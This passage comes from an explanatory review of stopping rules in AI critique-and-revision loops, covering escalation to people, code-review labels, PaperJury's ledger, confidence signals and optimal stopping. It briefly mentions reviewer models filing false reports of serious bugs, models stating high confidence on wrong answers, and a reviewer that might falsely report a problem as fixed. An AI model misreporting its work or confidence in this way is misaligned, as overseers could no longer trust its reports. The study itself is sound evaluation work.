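In MAKA, a high overall score can't make up for a failed condition. If the recommendation still fails when the critic has no rounds left, the critic escalates it to a person "rather than forcing acceptance", along with the failed checks and a list of the missing information. If the person overrules the critic, MAKA records the decision.

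Hoang and colleagues tested whether the critic could correct a poor choice of software tools after they removed some of the hints about which tools to use. On average, the critic raised the F1 score for tool selection from 0.29 to 0.67. They didn't test whether it escalated the right cases, so the argument for escalation depends mostly on what would otherwise happen to rejected work.

A rough calculation shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, and the reviewer rejects 36 per cent of correct programs and 99.4 per cent of buggy ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on HumanEval with the longest prompt. Each draft gets up to two independent reviews, and for simplicity, assume the revision between them doesn't change whether the draft is correct. About 117 correct drafts and 99 faulty ones would then fail both reviews.

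If the gate approves drafts the reviewer still rejects, it releases all 100 faulty drafts, just as if there had been no reviewer. If it escalates them to a person, about one faulty draft gets through, and the person has to check 216 drafts instead of 1,000. That number would rise to about 423, most of them correct, if the reviewer repeated its mistakes exactly instead of making them independently.

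Imbue recommends a similar division of labour earlier in the loop, where the fixer skips the hard findings and people look at them.

### Ranking findings instead of approving work

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product that neither approves nor rejects anything. This is the same Claude Code Review whose long comments Imbue gave to its fixers. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project on GitHub. Several agents look for different kinds of bug, and a further step checks their findings against the code's actual behaviour. Each finding then gets one of three labels:

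- **Important**: a bug that the author should fix before merging the change into the project.
- **Nit**: a minor issue that is worth fixing but should not hold up the change.
- **Pre-existing**: a bug that was already in the project.

The review's status on GitHub is "neutral" whatever it finds, even if it crashes or runs out of time, so it never blocks a merge. After a crash or timeout, the change can still go ahead, as it would at the Honegumi gate, but the failed review isn't recorded as an approval. A team that wants a gate can have its own software read the number of findings with each label and refuse to merge while any are Important.

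By default, the product doesn't comment on formatting or missing tests. Teams can change this with a file of instructions, and Anthropic suggests using it to limit minor findings because some files "can be polished forever". Its sample file allows at most five nits per review. Anthropic also suggests a rule against raising new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". At an average of 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per review, seven rounds would take more than two hours and cost $105 to $175. However, these limits are instructions to a model, which may not always follow them.

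Limiting nits doesn't prevent false reports of serious bugs, which were far more common than complaints about style in Jin and Chen's tests. A reviewer that made the same mistakes here would presumably label most of those false reports Important.

The author can't remove such a finding by disputing it either. Claude doesn't respond to replies to its comments, and a thumbs-down helps Anthropic tune the product later but changes nothing on the pull request. This does little harm while a person can ignore the finding and merge. If a team blocks every change that has an Important finding, one persistent false report could hold up sound work indefinitely.

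The decision to merge stays with people. In its guidance for companies, Anthropic recommends requiring approval from the people responsible for the affected code. Requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. Anthropic also advises teams to cancel approvals whenever the code changes, which prevents the problem at the Honegumi gate, where the last revision goes out without a review.

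### PaperJury

*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary program code, rather than a language model, to decide when to end the loop. The system reviews and revises computer-science papers before submission. Language models read the paper, argue about findings and draft edits, and the code keeps the records, counts the votes and applies the edits.

Before the first review, the system divides the paper into labelled passages and lists its central claims, which no edit may alter. Three models then read the whole paper, and each reports weaknesses with the passages that support them. The program merges duplicates and records the findings in a permanent ledger, along with their evidence, verdicts and edits. In later rounds, the reviewers read the revised paper without seeing their earlier comments. The system matches repeated findings to their earlier ledger entries, so a settled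 complaint should not count as new.

Minor and mechanical findings get a quick check. Serious findings that are open to dispute go to a trial. A defence model uses the whole paper to argue against the finding. A jury of other models judges the evidence in the relevant passages, influenced as little as possible by the first reviewer's wording. If the jurors don't agree enough, a larger panel can take over. The program computes the verdict, which requires a minimum number of votes and a majority.

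There are three possible outcomes, illustrated here with invented findings:

- **Drop.** A reviewer reports that two passages contradict each other, but they agree.
- **Fix.** A sentence describes the result in a table inaccurately, and a small edit can correct it.
- **Refer to the author.** A conclusion needs another experiment, which a writing system can't run.

The last outcome lets the loop end even though a real fault remains. Without it, when a paper is missing an experiment, the author model would have to keep rewriting the paper, or the reviewer would have to falsely report the problem as fixed.

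Only findings marked for fixing lead to edits. A model drafts each edit, and a series of checks tests whether it stays within the marked passage, keeps the cross-references intact, leaves the central claims alone and still lets the paper compile. Riskier edits get a more thorough check of their meaning. The program applies each accepted edit once and records it so that it can undo the edit later.

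PaperJury's stopping test uses the state of the ledger, the numbers of new and closed findings in the round, and the number of rounds so far, with a cap of five. No model has to declare the paper finished. But the models still supply the findings, so a fault that every reviewer misses never enters the ledger. PaperJury found about 64 per cent of the major problems that a panel of experts had listed, so its loop can end as designed while more than a third of them remain.

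### The comparison on twelve papers

Wang and colleagues compared PaperJury with four other systems on 12 papers about computer vision, language processing and machine learning. The closest competitor was a loop in which a model judged the findings and decided when to stop.

| Measure | PaperJury | Loop with a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds per paper | 3.08 | 3.33 |
| Papers that reached the five-round cap | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
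| Proposed edits blocked by checks | 33 of 194 | 6 of 178 |
| Applied edits that were unsafe | 4 of 161 | 19 of 172 |
| Audited verdicts that experts agreed with | 88.7% | 68.1% |
| Average hours per paper | 2.47 | 2.06 |

The figures for rounds are weak evidence. PaperJury took 37 rounds in total and the other loop took 40, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the 24 runs reached the cap, both in the judge's loop, but that would happen about 24 per cent of the time if chance alone decided which runs reached it.

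Wang and colleagues take the stopping decision away from models because, they say, a model asked whether it is finished tends to say yes. They don't measure this, and it fits poorly with those two runs, where the judge had evidently not said yes after five rounds. The judge's stopping point did vary more from paper to paper, so inconsistency may be a better objection to using the judge than leniency.

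The difference is much larger for unsafe edits, which are applied edits that broke the safety rules, for example by changing a neighbouring claim or breaking a reference. The rate was 2.5 per cent for PaperJury and 11.0 per cent for the judge's loop. The counts pool edits from all 12 papers, so one badly edited paper could account for many of the 19 unsafe edits.

The checks on edits seem to explain most of this difference. Wang and colleagues ran versions of PaperJury with one component missing on six of the papers. The share of unsafe edits rose from 2.9 to 18.1 per cent without the checks, and to 11.2 per cent without the protected list of claims. Removing the trial had little effect on safety but lowered experts' agreement with the verdicts from 88.1 to 72.8 per cent.

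None of these versions replaced only PaperJury's coded stopping test with a model's decision, so the experiment can't isolate the test's value. The most relevant result comes from a version without the usual limits on reviewing, including the five-round cap. Its six runs still ended by themselves, after an average of 3.67 rounds. That average and the published spread are consistent with four runs of four rounds and two of three. A rule based on the ledger can evidently end a loop without a cap, at least on these papers.

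PaperJury took about 25 minutes longer per paper than the judge's loop and used 6.76 million tokens. The extra time is probably worthwhile for an author about to submit months of work, because PaperJury damages fewer sentences.

### The price of outside control

A stopping rule computed in code is applied consistently, but it can make the same mistake every time. The Honegumi gate is also such a rule, and it approves a bad program whenever the reviewer rejects it twice. PaperJury's rule is better because it depends on what has happened to each finding, but it is still affected by the models' mistakes. The experts who audited dropped findings reached a judgment on 39 of them and disagreed with the verdict on five, most often because they thought the finding was valid and fixable. If a later reviewer raises a wrongly dropped finding again, the ledger that prevents endless repetition may also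 prevent the error from being corrected.

Tests have a similar weakness. Anthropic advises developers to let Claude keep working until the tests and the build pass, because having a person check everything creates a bottleneck. This gives the loop a definite end, but it can miss errors in behaviour the tests don't cover. The filter that runs reviewers' proposed fixes has the same limit.

Outside control can also cost more than it saves, and whether it is worth the money may change from one model to the next. Anthropic's system of planner, author and evaluator cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent when each built a game-making program, but the single agent's games didn't respond to the player. When Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the system could use one evaluation at the end instead of one at every stage, and the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that the author could already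 do reliably alone.

Giving the decision to a person introduces a different kind of error. More than half of the drafts that reached the person in the earlier calculation were correct, and someone who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to approve without reading, so requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the draft. Hoang and colleagues hope that a clear record of evidence will reduce this tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, known as automation bias, but their experiments didn't measure how carefully people checked.

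People may check more carefully if the loop gives them a narrower question. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* recommends giving each unresolved finding a named owner and stating what evidence would settle it. In Contrast Security's email run, for example, a developer would have chosen one remedy for the old route instead of judging the whole change.

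## When to stop, and which version to keep

A developer who can't rely on the reviewer's approval needs another rule for ending the loop. It might depend on the number of rounds, how much the draft changed, a score, or the author's confidence. The developer also has to choose which draft to keep, because the latest may be worse than an earlier one.

### Round caps

A round cap guarantees that revision ends, but it doesn't adjust to how much revision the work needs. A cap of four can waste three rounds on an easy task and cut off a hard one that is still improving.

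The right number of rounds also depends on the model. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised texts for up to eight rounds with exact feedback. Some had almost stopped improving after a few rounds, while others, including Llama 3.1 8B, were still making real gains near the end.

One way to choose a cap on the number of rounds is to estimate how soon a loop reaches its best score. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) did this for loops in which one model writes a story and another edits it. With editors of 7 billion parameters or more, it estimated a 90 per cent chance of reaching the highest score within five rounds. The highest-scoring story may come from an earlier round than the fifth.

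Running a fixed number of rounds exposes finished work to more revision. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) measured this with code written by models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In one set-up without early stopping, the loop broke more programs than it fixed in every round, for a net loss of 6, then 7, then 22. When the loop stopped as soon as a program ran successfully, the number of problems solved rose with more rounds. The counts come from single runs, but they show that the stopping rule can determine whether the same reviser helps or does harm.

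### Drafts that stop changing

Another rule ends the loop when successive drafts are nearly the same. Wu and colleagues found that edits to abstracts shrank quickly. They suggest stopping once the change stays below a small threshold for several rounds in a row, perhaps also checking that the word count is stable. They prefer this to waiting for a round with no change, which came later and less consistently in their experiments.

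A program can measure how much a draft has changed using little compute, without asking a model to judge it. But the measurement doesn't show whether the draft is good, and an author stuck on a wrong answer looks the same as one that has finished. A small change can also matter a great deal, as when adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

### Scores that stop rising

A loop can instead stop when the reviewer's score stops rising. This rule at least uses an estimate of quality, but scores from a model are noisy, and the difference between two scores is noisier than either. Suppose a draft really improves by 0.02 each round on a scale from 0 to 1, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.09. The score would fail to rise about 44 per cent of the time, and the loop would stop too early.

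A score can also rise when the work hasn't improved. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) warns that treating the share of checks passed as a measure of quality overstates the benefit of repair.

### Stated and measured confidence

A model's stated confidence in its answer can be a poor guide to whether it should keep revising. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had deepseek-v4-flash state its confidence with each answer to 100 questions from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. They tried stopping the loop at a confidence of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. At all four thresholds, the loop stopped after the first answer to every question, although only 77 to 81 per cent of the answers were right. The model always stated a confidence of at least 0.9, so none of the thresholds could separate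 right answers from wrong ones.

A different signal worked better. The model reviewed its own answer and either proposed a correction or wrote CONFIRMED, which ended the loop. Yu and colleagues compared these verdicts with the correct answers on 500 questions:

| Verdict on the first answer | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 68% | 16% |
| Sent for revision | 6% | 10% |

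The verdict was accurate for 78 per cent of the questions. Yu and colleagues call it a calibrated form of self-checking, which seems generous. A model that confirmed every answer would have been accurate for 74 per cent, and this one confirmed 16 of every 26 wrong answers. The main benefit was that it left about 92 per cent of the right answers alone.

With this exit, accuracy was 74.0 per cent, against 73.8 for a single answer and 71.2 for a loop that always ran to its full depth. These differences could be due to chance. On the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 26.2 to 40.4 per cent. The starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6 per cent of such problems right on its first attempt in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Some of the gain may come from fixing the format.

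Feedback models in this kind of loop often approve drafts quickly. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the feedback model in its Self-Refine runs accepted the first draft on most questions.

Confidence may be more useful if a program measures it instead of asking the model. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a few candidates get nearly all the probability, the model is in a sense confident. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) recorded this confidence throughout a model's reasoning and averaged it over 16 successive stretches. A small network then decided whether to accept the answer, check the reasoning again or try another method.

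How confidence changed over time mattered more than its level at any one point. Confidence was slightly higher at the start of wrong solutions, but higher towards the end of right ones. A rule based only on confidence at the start would therefore favour wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues tested a version that explores several attempts per problem. When the network accepted at least half of the attempts, the final answer was right for 87 of 94 problems. On the hardest of the four competitions, it was right for 16 of 20. These figures may be too high, because the test covered all 120 competition problems, including the 30 per cent used for the network's training examples.

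### A two-part test for telescope proposals

Combining two signals should reduce the risk that chance ends the loop. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, describe a system that reviews and rewrites abstracts of proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope. It stops when two conditions hold together:

- the similarity between the new draft and the previous one is above 0.90;
- the reviewer's score has changed by less than one point.

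Wang and colleagues stop the revision loop when the text barely changes and the score stays the same, or after three rounds regardless. They require both conditions because either one alone can be misleading. The author model sometimes responds to criticism with trivial edits while the reviewer repeats its comments, and the score may stay the same by chance while the text is still changing.

Requiring both similar drafts and a stable score before stopping helps when only one signal is misleading, but both can mislead when the author model is stuck. If the model barely changes the text, the drafts will be similar and the score is unlikely to change much, so the loop stops even though the reviewer's complaints may be valid and unanswered.

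The one-point limit also looks too loose. The first revision raised the share of proposals accepted from about 33 to 99 per cent, but it moved the average score by 0.99 points, which is within the limit. The second revision moved the score by only 0.09 points and acceptance by 0.75 percentage points.

The jump to 99 per cent isn't strong evidence that the proposals became good. To test the reviewer, Wang and colleagues spoiled accepted abstracts by deleting sentences, shuffling the rest and replacing precise details with vague ones. The single reviewer used in the loop rejected only 58 per cent of these, and a fuller panel with extra checks rejected 47 per cent.

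### Four exits in a fixed order

Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on the same drafts. The study measures the change between drafts with this formula:

```
d(t) = 1 − [e(t) · e(t−1)] / (|e(t)| × |e(t−1)|)
```

Here e(t) is a vector of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of draft t. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. AstroReview's similarity of 0.90 would be a distance of 0.10 if both systems represented text in the same way.

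From the second round, the loop checks four exits in order:

1. The reviewer's feedback begins with "APPROVED".
2. The distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.
3. After a warm-up period, the quality score has not risen since the previous round.
4. The loop has reached its cap of six rounds.

Shrivastava describes the loop as stopping only when the answer has both stopped changing and stopped improving, but in the published code either the second or the third exit is enough. The results fit the code. The loop stopped after 2.40 rounds on average with all four exits, and after 3.92 with only the distance rule and the cap. Requiring both conditions could not have made the loop stop sooner than the distance rule alone.

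Only the fourth exit guarantees that the loop ends. The counter rises by one each round, and the last check stops the loop at the cap regardless of the drafts, scores or reviewer's comments. An earlier version of the project included the stronger claim that each revision brings the text closer to a fixed point by at least a constant factor. Shrivastava withdrew it because nobody has shown that a language model behaves this way, and because the same request can produce different text each time. Distances shrank on average, but only about 5 per cent of runs showed a decrease in every round, so the second exit waits for two small changes.

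For each of the 60 questions, Shrivastava worked out where each rule would have stopped in the same six drafts. The table shows how many tokens each rule would have used, relative to running all six rounds.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.00 | baseline | 0.670 |
| Reviewer's approval | 6.00 | no change | 0.670 |
| Small distance between drafts | 3.92 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
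| Always three rounds | 3.00 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.00 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| All four exits | 2.40 | 129% more | 0.666 |
| Best draft in hindsight | 2.73 | 170% more | 0.785 |

The distance rule saved 38 per cent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality (p = 0.81), though the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. A plain cap of three rounds saved more and scored about the same, so the distance rule had no advantage over a lower cap on these questions.

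Using all four exits reduced the number of rounds but raised the total cost, because the loop had to score every draft to check the third exit.

The first draft scored highest of all the practical choices. Its lead of 0.030 over the sixth draft could easily be chance (p = 0.17), but revision showed no sign of helping with these short answers.

### The best draft in hindsight

Choosing each question's highest-scoring draft after the fact raised the average score by 0.115 over the sixth draft and by 0.085 over the first. Shrivastava concludes that stopping early is easy and that the remaining problem is finding the best round.

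Some of the 0.115 gain must be noise, since the same scores were used to choose each winning draft and to measure its quality. The p-value of about 4 in 100 billion doesn't show that the gain is real, because the highest of the six drafts' scores can never be lower than the sixth draft's.

Suppose the six drafts were equally good and their scores differed only through independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of six such scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The noise needed to produce the whole gain is therefore:

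0.115 / 1.27 ≈ 0.09

The published results suggest that the scores vary at least this much. With 60 questions, an average lead of 0.030 and a p-value of 0.17 imply that the gap between the first and sixth drafts varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If noise alone caused that variation, each score would have a standard deviation of about 0.12. Noise could account for the whole gain, though this doesn't prove that it does, since some of the variation is presumably real.

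If all six drafts were equally likely to win, the average winning round would be 3.5. It was 2.73, which is evidence against pure noise. The earlier drafts may have been better, or ties may have gone to the earlier draft.

A second judge whose errors were independent of the first's could show how much of the 0.115 gain is real. The first judge would choose the best draft for each question, and the second would score that draft and the sixth. If the gain were only noise, the second judge's scores for the two would not differ on average. If the chosen drafts scored 0.04 higher on a comparable scale, about a third of the gain would be real. Running the same 8-billion-parameter model again would not be enough, because it could repeat a systematic bias, such as favoring longer answers.

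### Optimal stopping

Even with exact scores, a revision loop would still need a rule for when the next improvement is worth the extra computation. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, like deciding when to stop waiting for a better offer on a house.

In their experiment, a model repeatedly rewrites a program to make it faster and less demanding of memory. A program that fails its tests scores 0, and a working one scores up to 1 depending on its efficiency. The system keeps the best version so far. The stopping rule should maximise the average of

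```
β × (best score so far) − c × (number of rounds)
```

where β is the value of a full point and c is the cost of a round. The loop can run for at most ten rounds. The analysis makes four main assumptions:

- every round costs the same;
- the outcome of a round depends only on the current best score and chance, not on earlier rounds;
- with the same luck, starting from a higher score never leads to a lower one;
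- the gain from a round shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as the score rises.

Hammar and colleagues used 50 programming tasks to estimate how scores change. The last two assumptions matched the estimated curves, and the proof treats them as exactly true.

Under these assumptions, the best rule is to stop once the best score so far reaches a fixed threshold. Another round is worth running if β times the expected gain is more than c. The expected gain shrinks as the best score rises, so this condition holds only below some threshold. The best score can't fall, so once a round isn't worth running, no later round will be either. There is therefore never a reason to run a round that isn't worthwhile in the hope of a better one afterwards, and the threshold is the same in every round.

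For example, suppose a full point is worth $1 and a round costs 1 cent. If the expected gain is 0.04 at a score of 0.5, another round brings in 4 cents and is worth running. If the expected gain is only 0.005 at a score of 0.9, another round brings in half a cent, so the loop should stop.

Hammar and colleagues tested the rule on 50 other tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Each round cost between a quarter of a cent and 1 cent, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four. They tried four values of β with each model, and in all 12 cases the threshold rule had a higher average value than fixed caps of one to six rounds and an earlier adaptive method. The best fixed cap changed with β because more rounds are worthwhile when quality is worth more.

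The threshold rule could run for up to ten rounds, while the longest cap was six, so part of its advantage at high values of β may come from the extra rounds. The cost of a round included only the model's fees, not the work of running the tests.

### When revision does harm

In this model, a bad revision wastes money but can't lower the score, because the system discards it and keeps the earlier version. The assumption that gains shrink but never turn negative is therefore consistent with the evidence that revision spoils good work. If nine revisions in ten break the program and the tenth raises its score by 0.2, the expected gain is still 0.02 per round.

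That protection depends on tests that show which version is better. A loop with no outside evidence usually keeps the latest draft, and revising can make the work worse on average. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, revision is expected to lower accuracy whenever accuracy is above the level at which it would eventually settle.

A stopping threshold could work in a revision loop if we knew how likely the current answer was to be right, but we can only estimate that. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* points out that a small error in the estimate can make revisions that do harm on average look worthwhile, so the system keeps revising when it should stop. The paper recommends a cautious default when the evidence is too weak to show whether another revision would help.

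*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* also describes quality that rises to a peak and then declines. This can happen when the easy mistakes run out, but not when the repair and retention rates are constant and retention is higher than repair. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. Of the 30 wrong ones, 20 have a 50 per cent chance of being repaired in each round and 10 have none. Each round also spoils 5 per cent of the right answers, and for simplicity these stay wrong. The average number right goes from 70 to 76.5, 77.7, 76.3 and 73.7 over four rounds. A cap of two rounds would be best here, but a developer would need to know the correct answers to find that out.

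### Choosing among saved versions

A loop that saves every version doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), a system that builds 3D scenes by writing code, saves each round and ranks the rounds at the end by their score on a rubric. Ties go to the round with fewer errors in the system's automatic checks, then to the earlier round.

Saving drafts is easy, but choosing among them requires a judge that can tell which is better. In the invented case from the first section, 90 of 100 first answers are right, and one round of revision spoils 9 and repairs 5. The first draft and the revision are both right for 81 questions, and exactly one of them is right for 14. Always keeping the revision gives 86 right answers, choosing by coin toss gives 88 on average, and always keeping the first draft gives 90. To do better than 90, a judge has to choose correctly in more than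 9 of those 14 cases, or about 64 per cent.

Choosing among versions can also fail to help when the judge and the final measure use different criteria. *MatLoom* (2026), which generates surface materials for computer graphics from written descriptions, compared its automatic choice with the last revision in 423 cases. On one measure of how well the image matched the text, the chosen version scored higher in 42.1 per cent of cases, lower in 32.4 per cent and the same in the rest. But a separate judge scored the chosen versions 1.04 points lower on average.

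For this reason, the judge that chooses a version should not be the only one to measure the benefit. *Return or Revise?* (2026) describes a system that learns whether to return a draft answer or its revision. Some variants can also return an answer written without seeing the draft. The researchers had a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, rescore the same decisions. Shrivastava's 0.115 needs a similar check.

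A system can also choose which version to keep in every round. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) tries to counter false findings and over-editing by letting the loop leave a text unchanged. Each round compares the unchanged text with a critical revision and a synthesis of the two. Fresh judges rank the three without knowing which is which, and the system combines their rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for a higher place.

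This makes "do nothing" a possible result, but not a likely one. If the three versions are equally good and the judges rank them at random, the unchanged text wins a third of the time. It would win two rounds in a row about one time in nine, so good work could still drift.

One remedy is to accept a new version only if it beats the current one by a clear margin. *ReForge* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite the rules a video player uses to choose picture quality as network conditions change. A revision replaces the current rules only if its average gain exceeds the simulation's noise and it does not fall clearly below the best earlier result on any network.

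Even that test can overstate a revision's gain, because the system uses the same 16 recorded episodes from each network to suggest the revision and to judge it. Opus also sees how its earlier attempts scored, so it can gradually fit its rules to those recordings. The researchers therefore measure the gain on other episodes from the same network that were not used in the revision.
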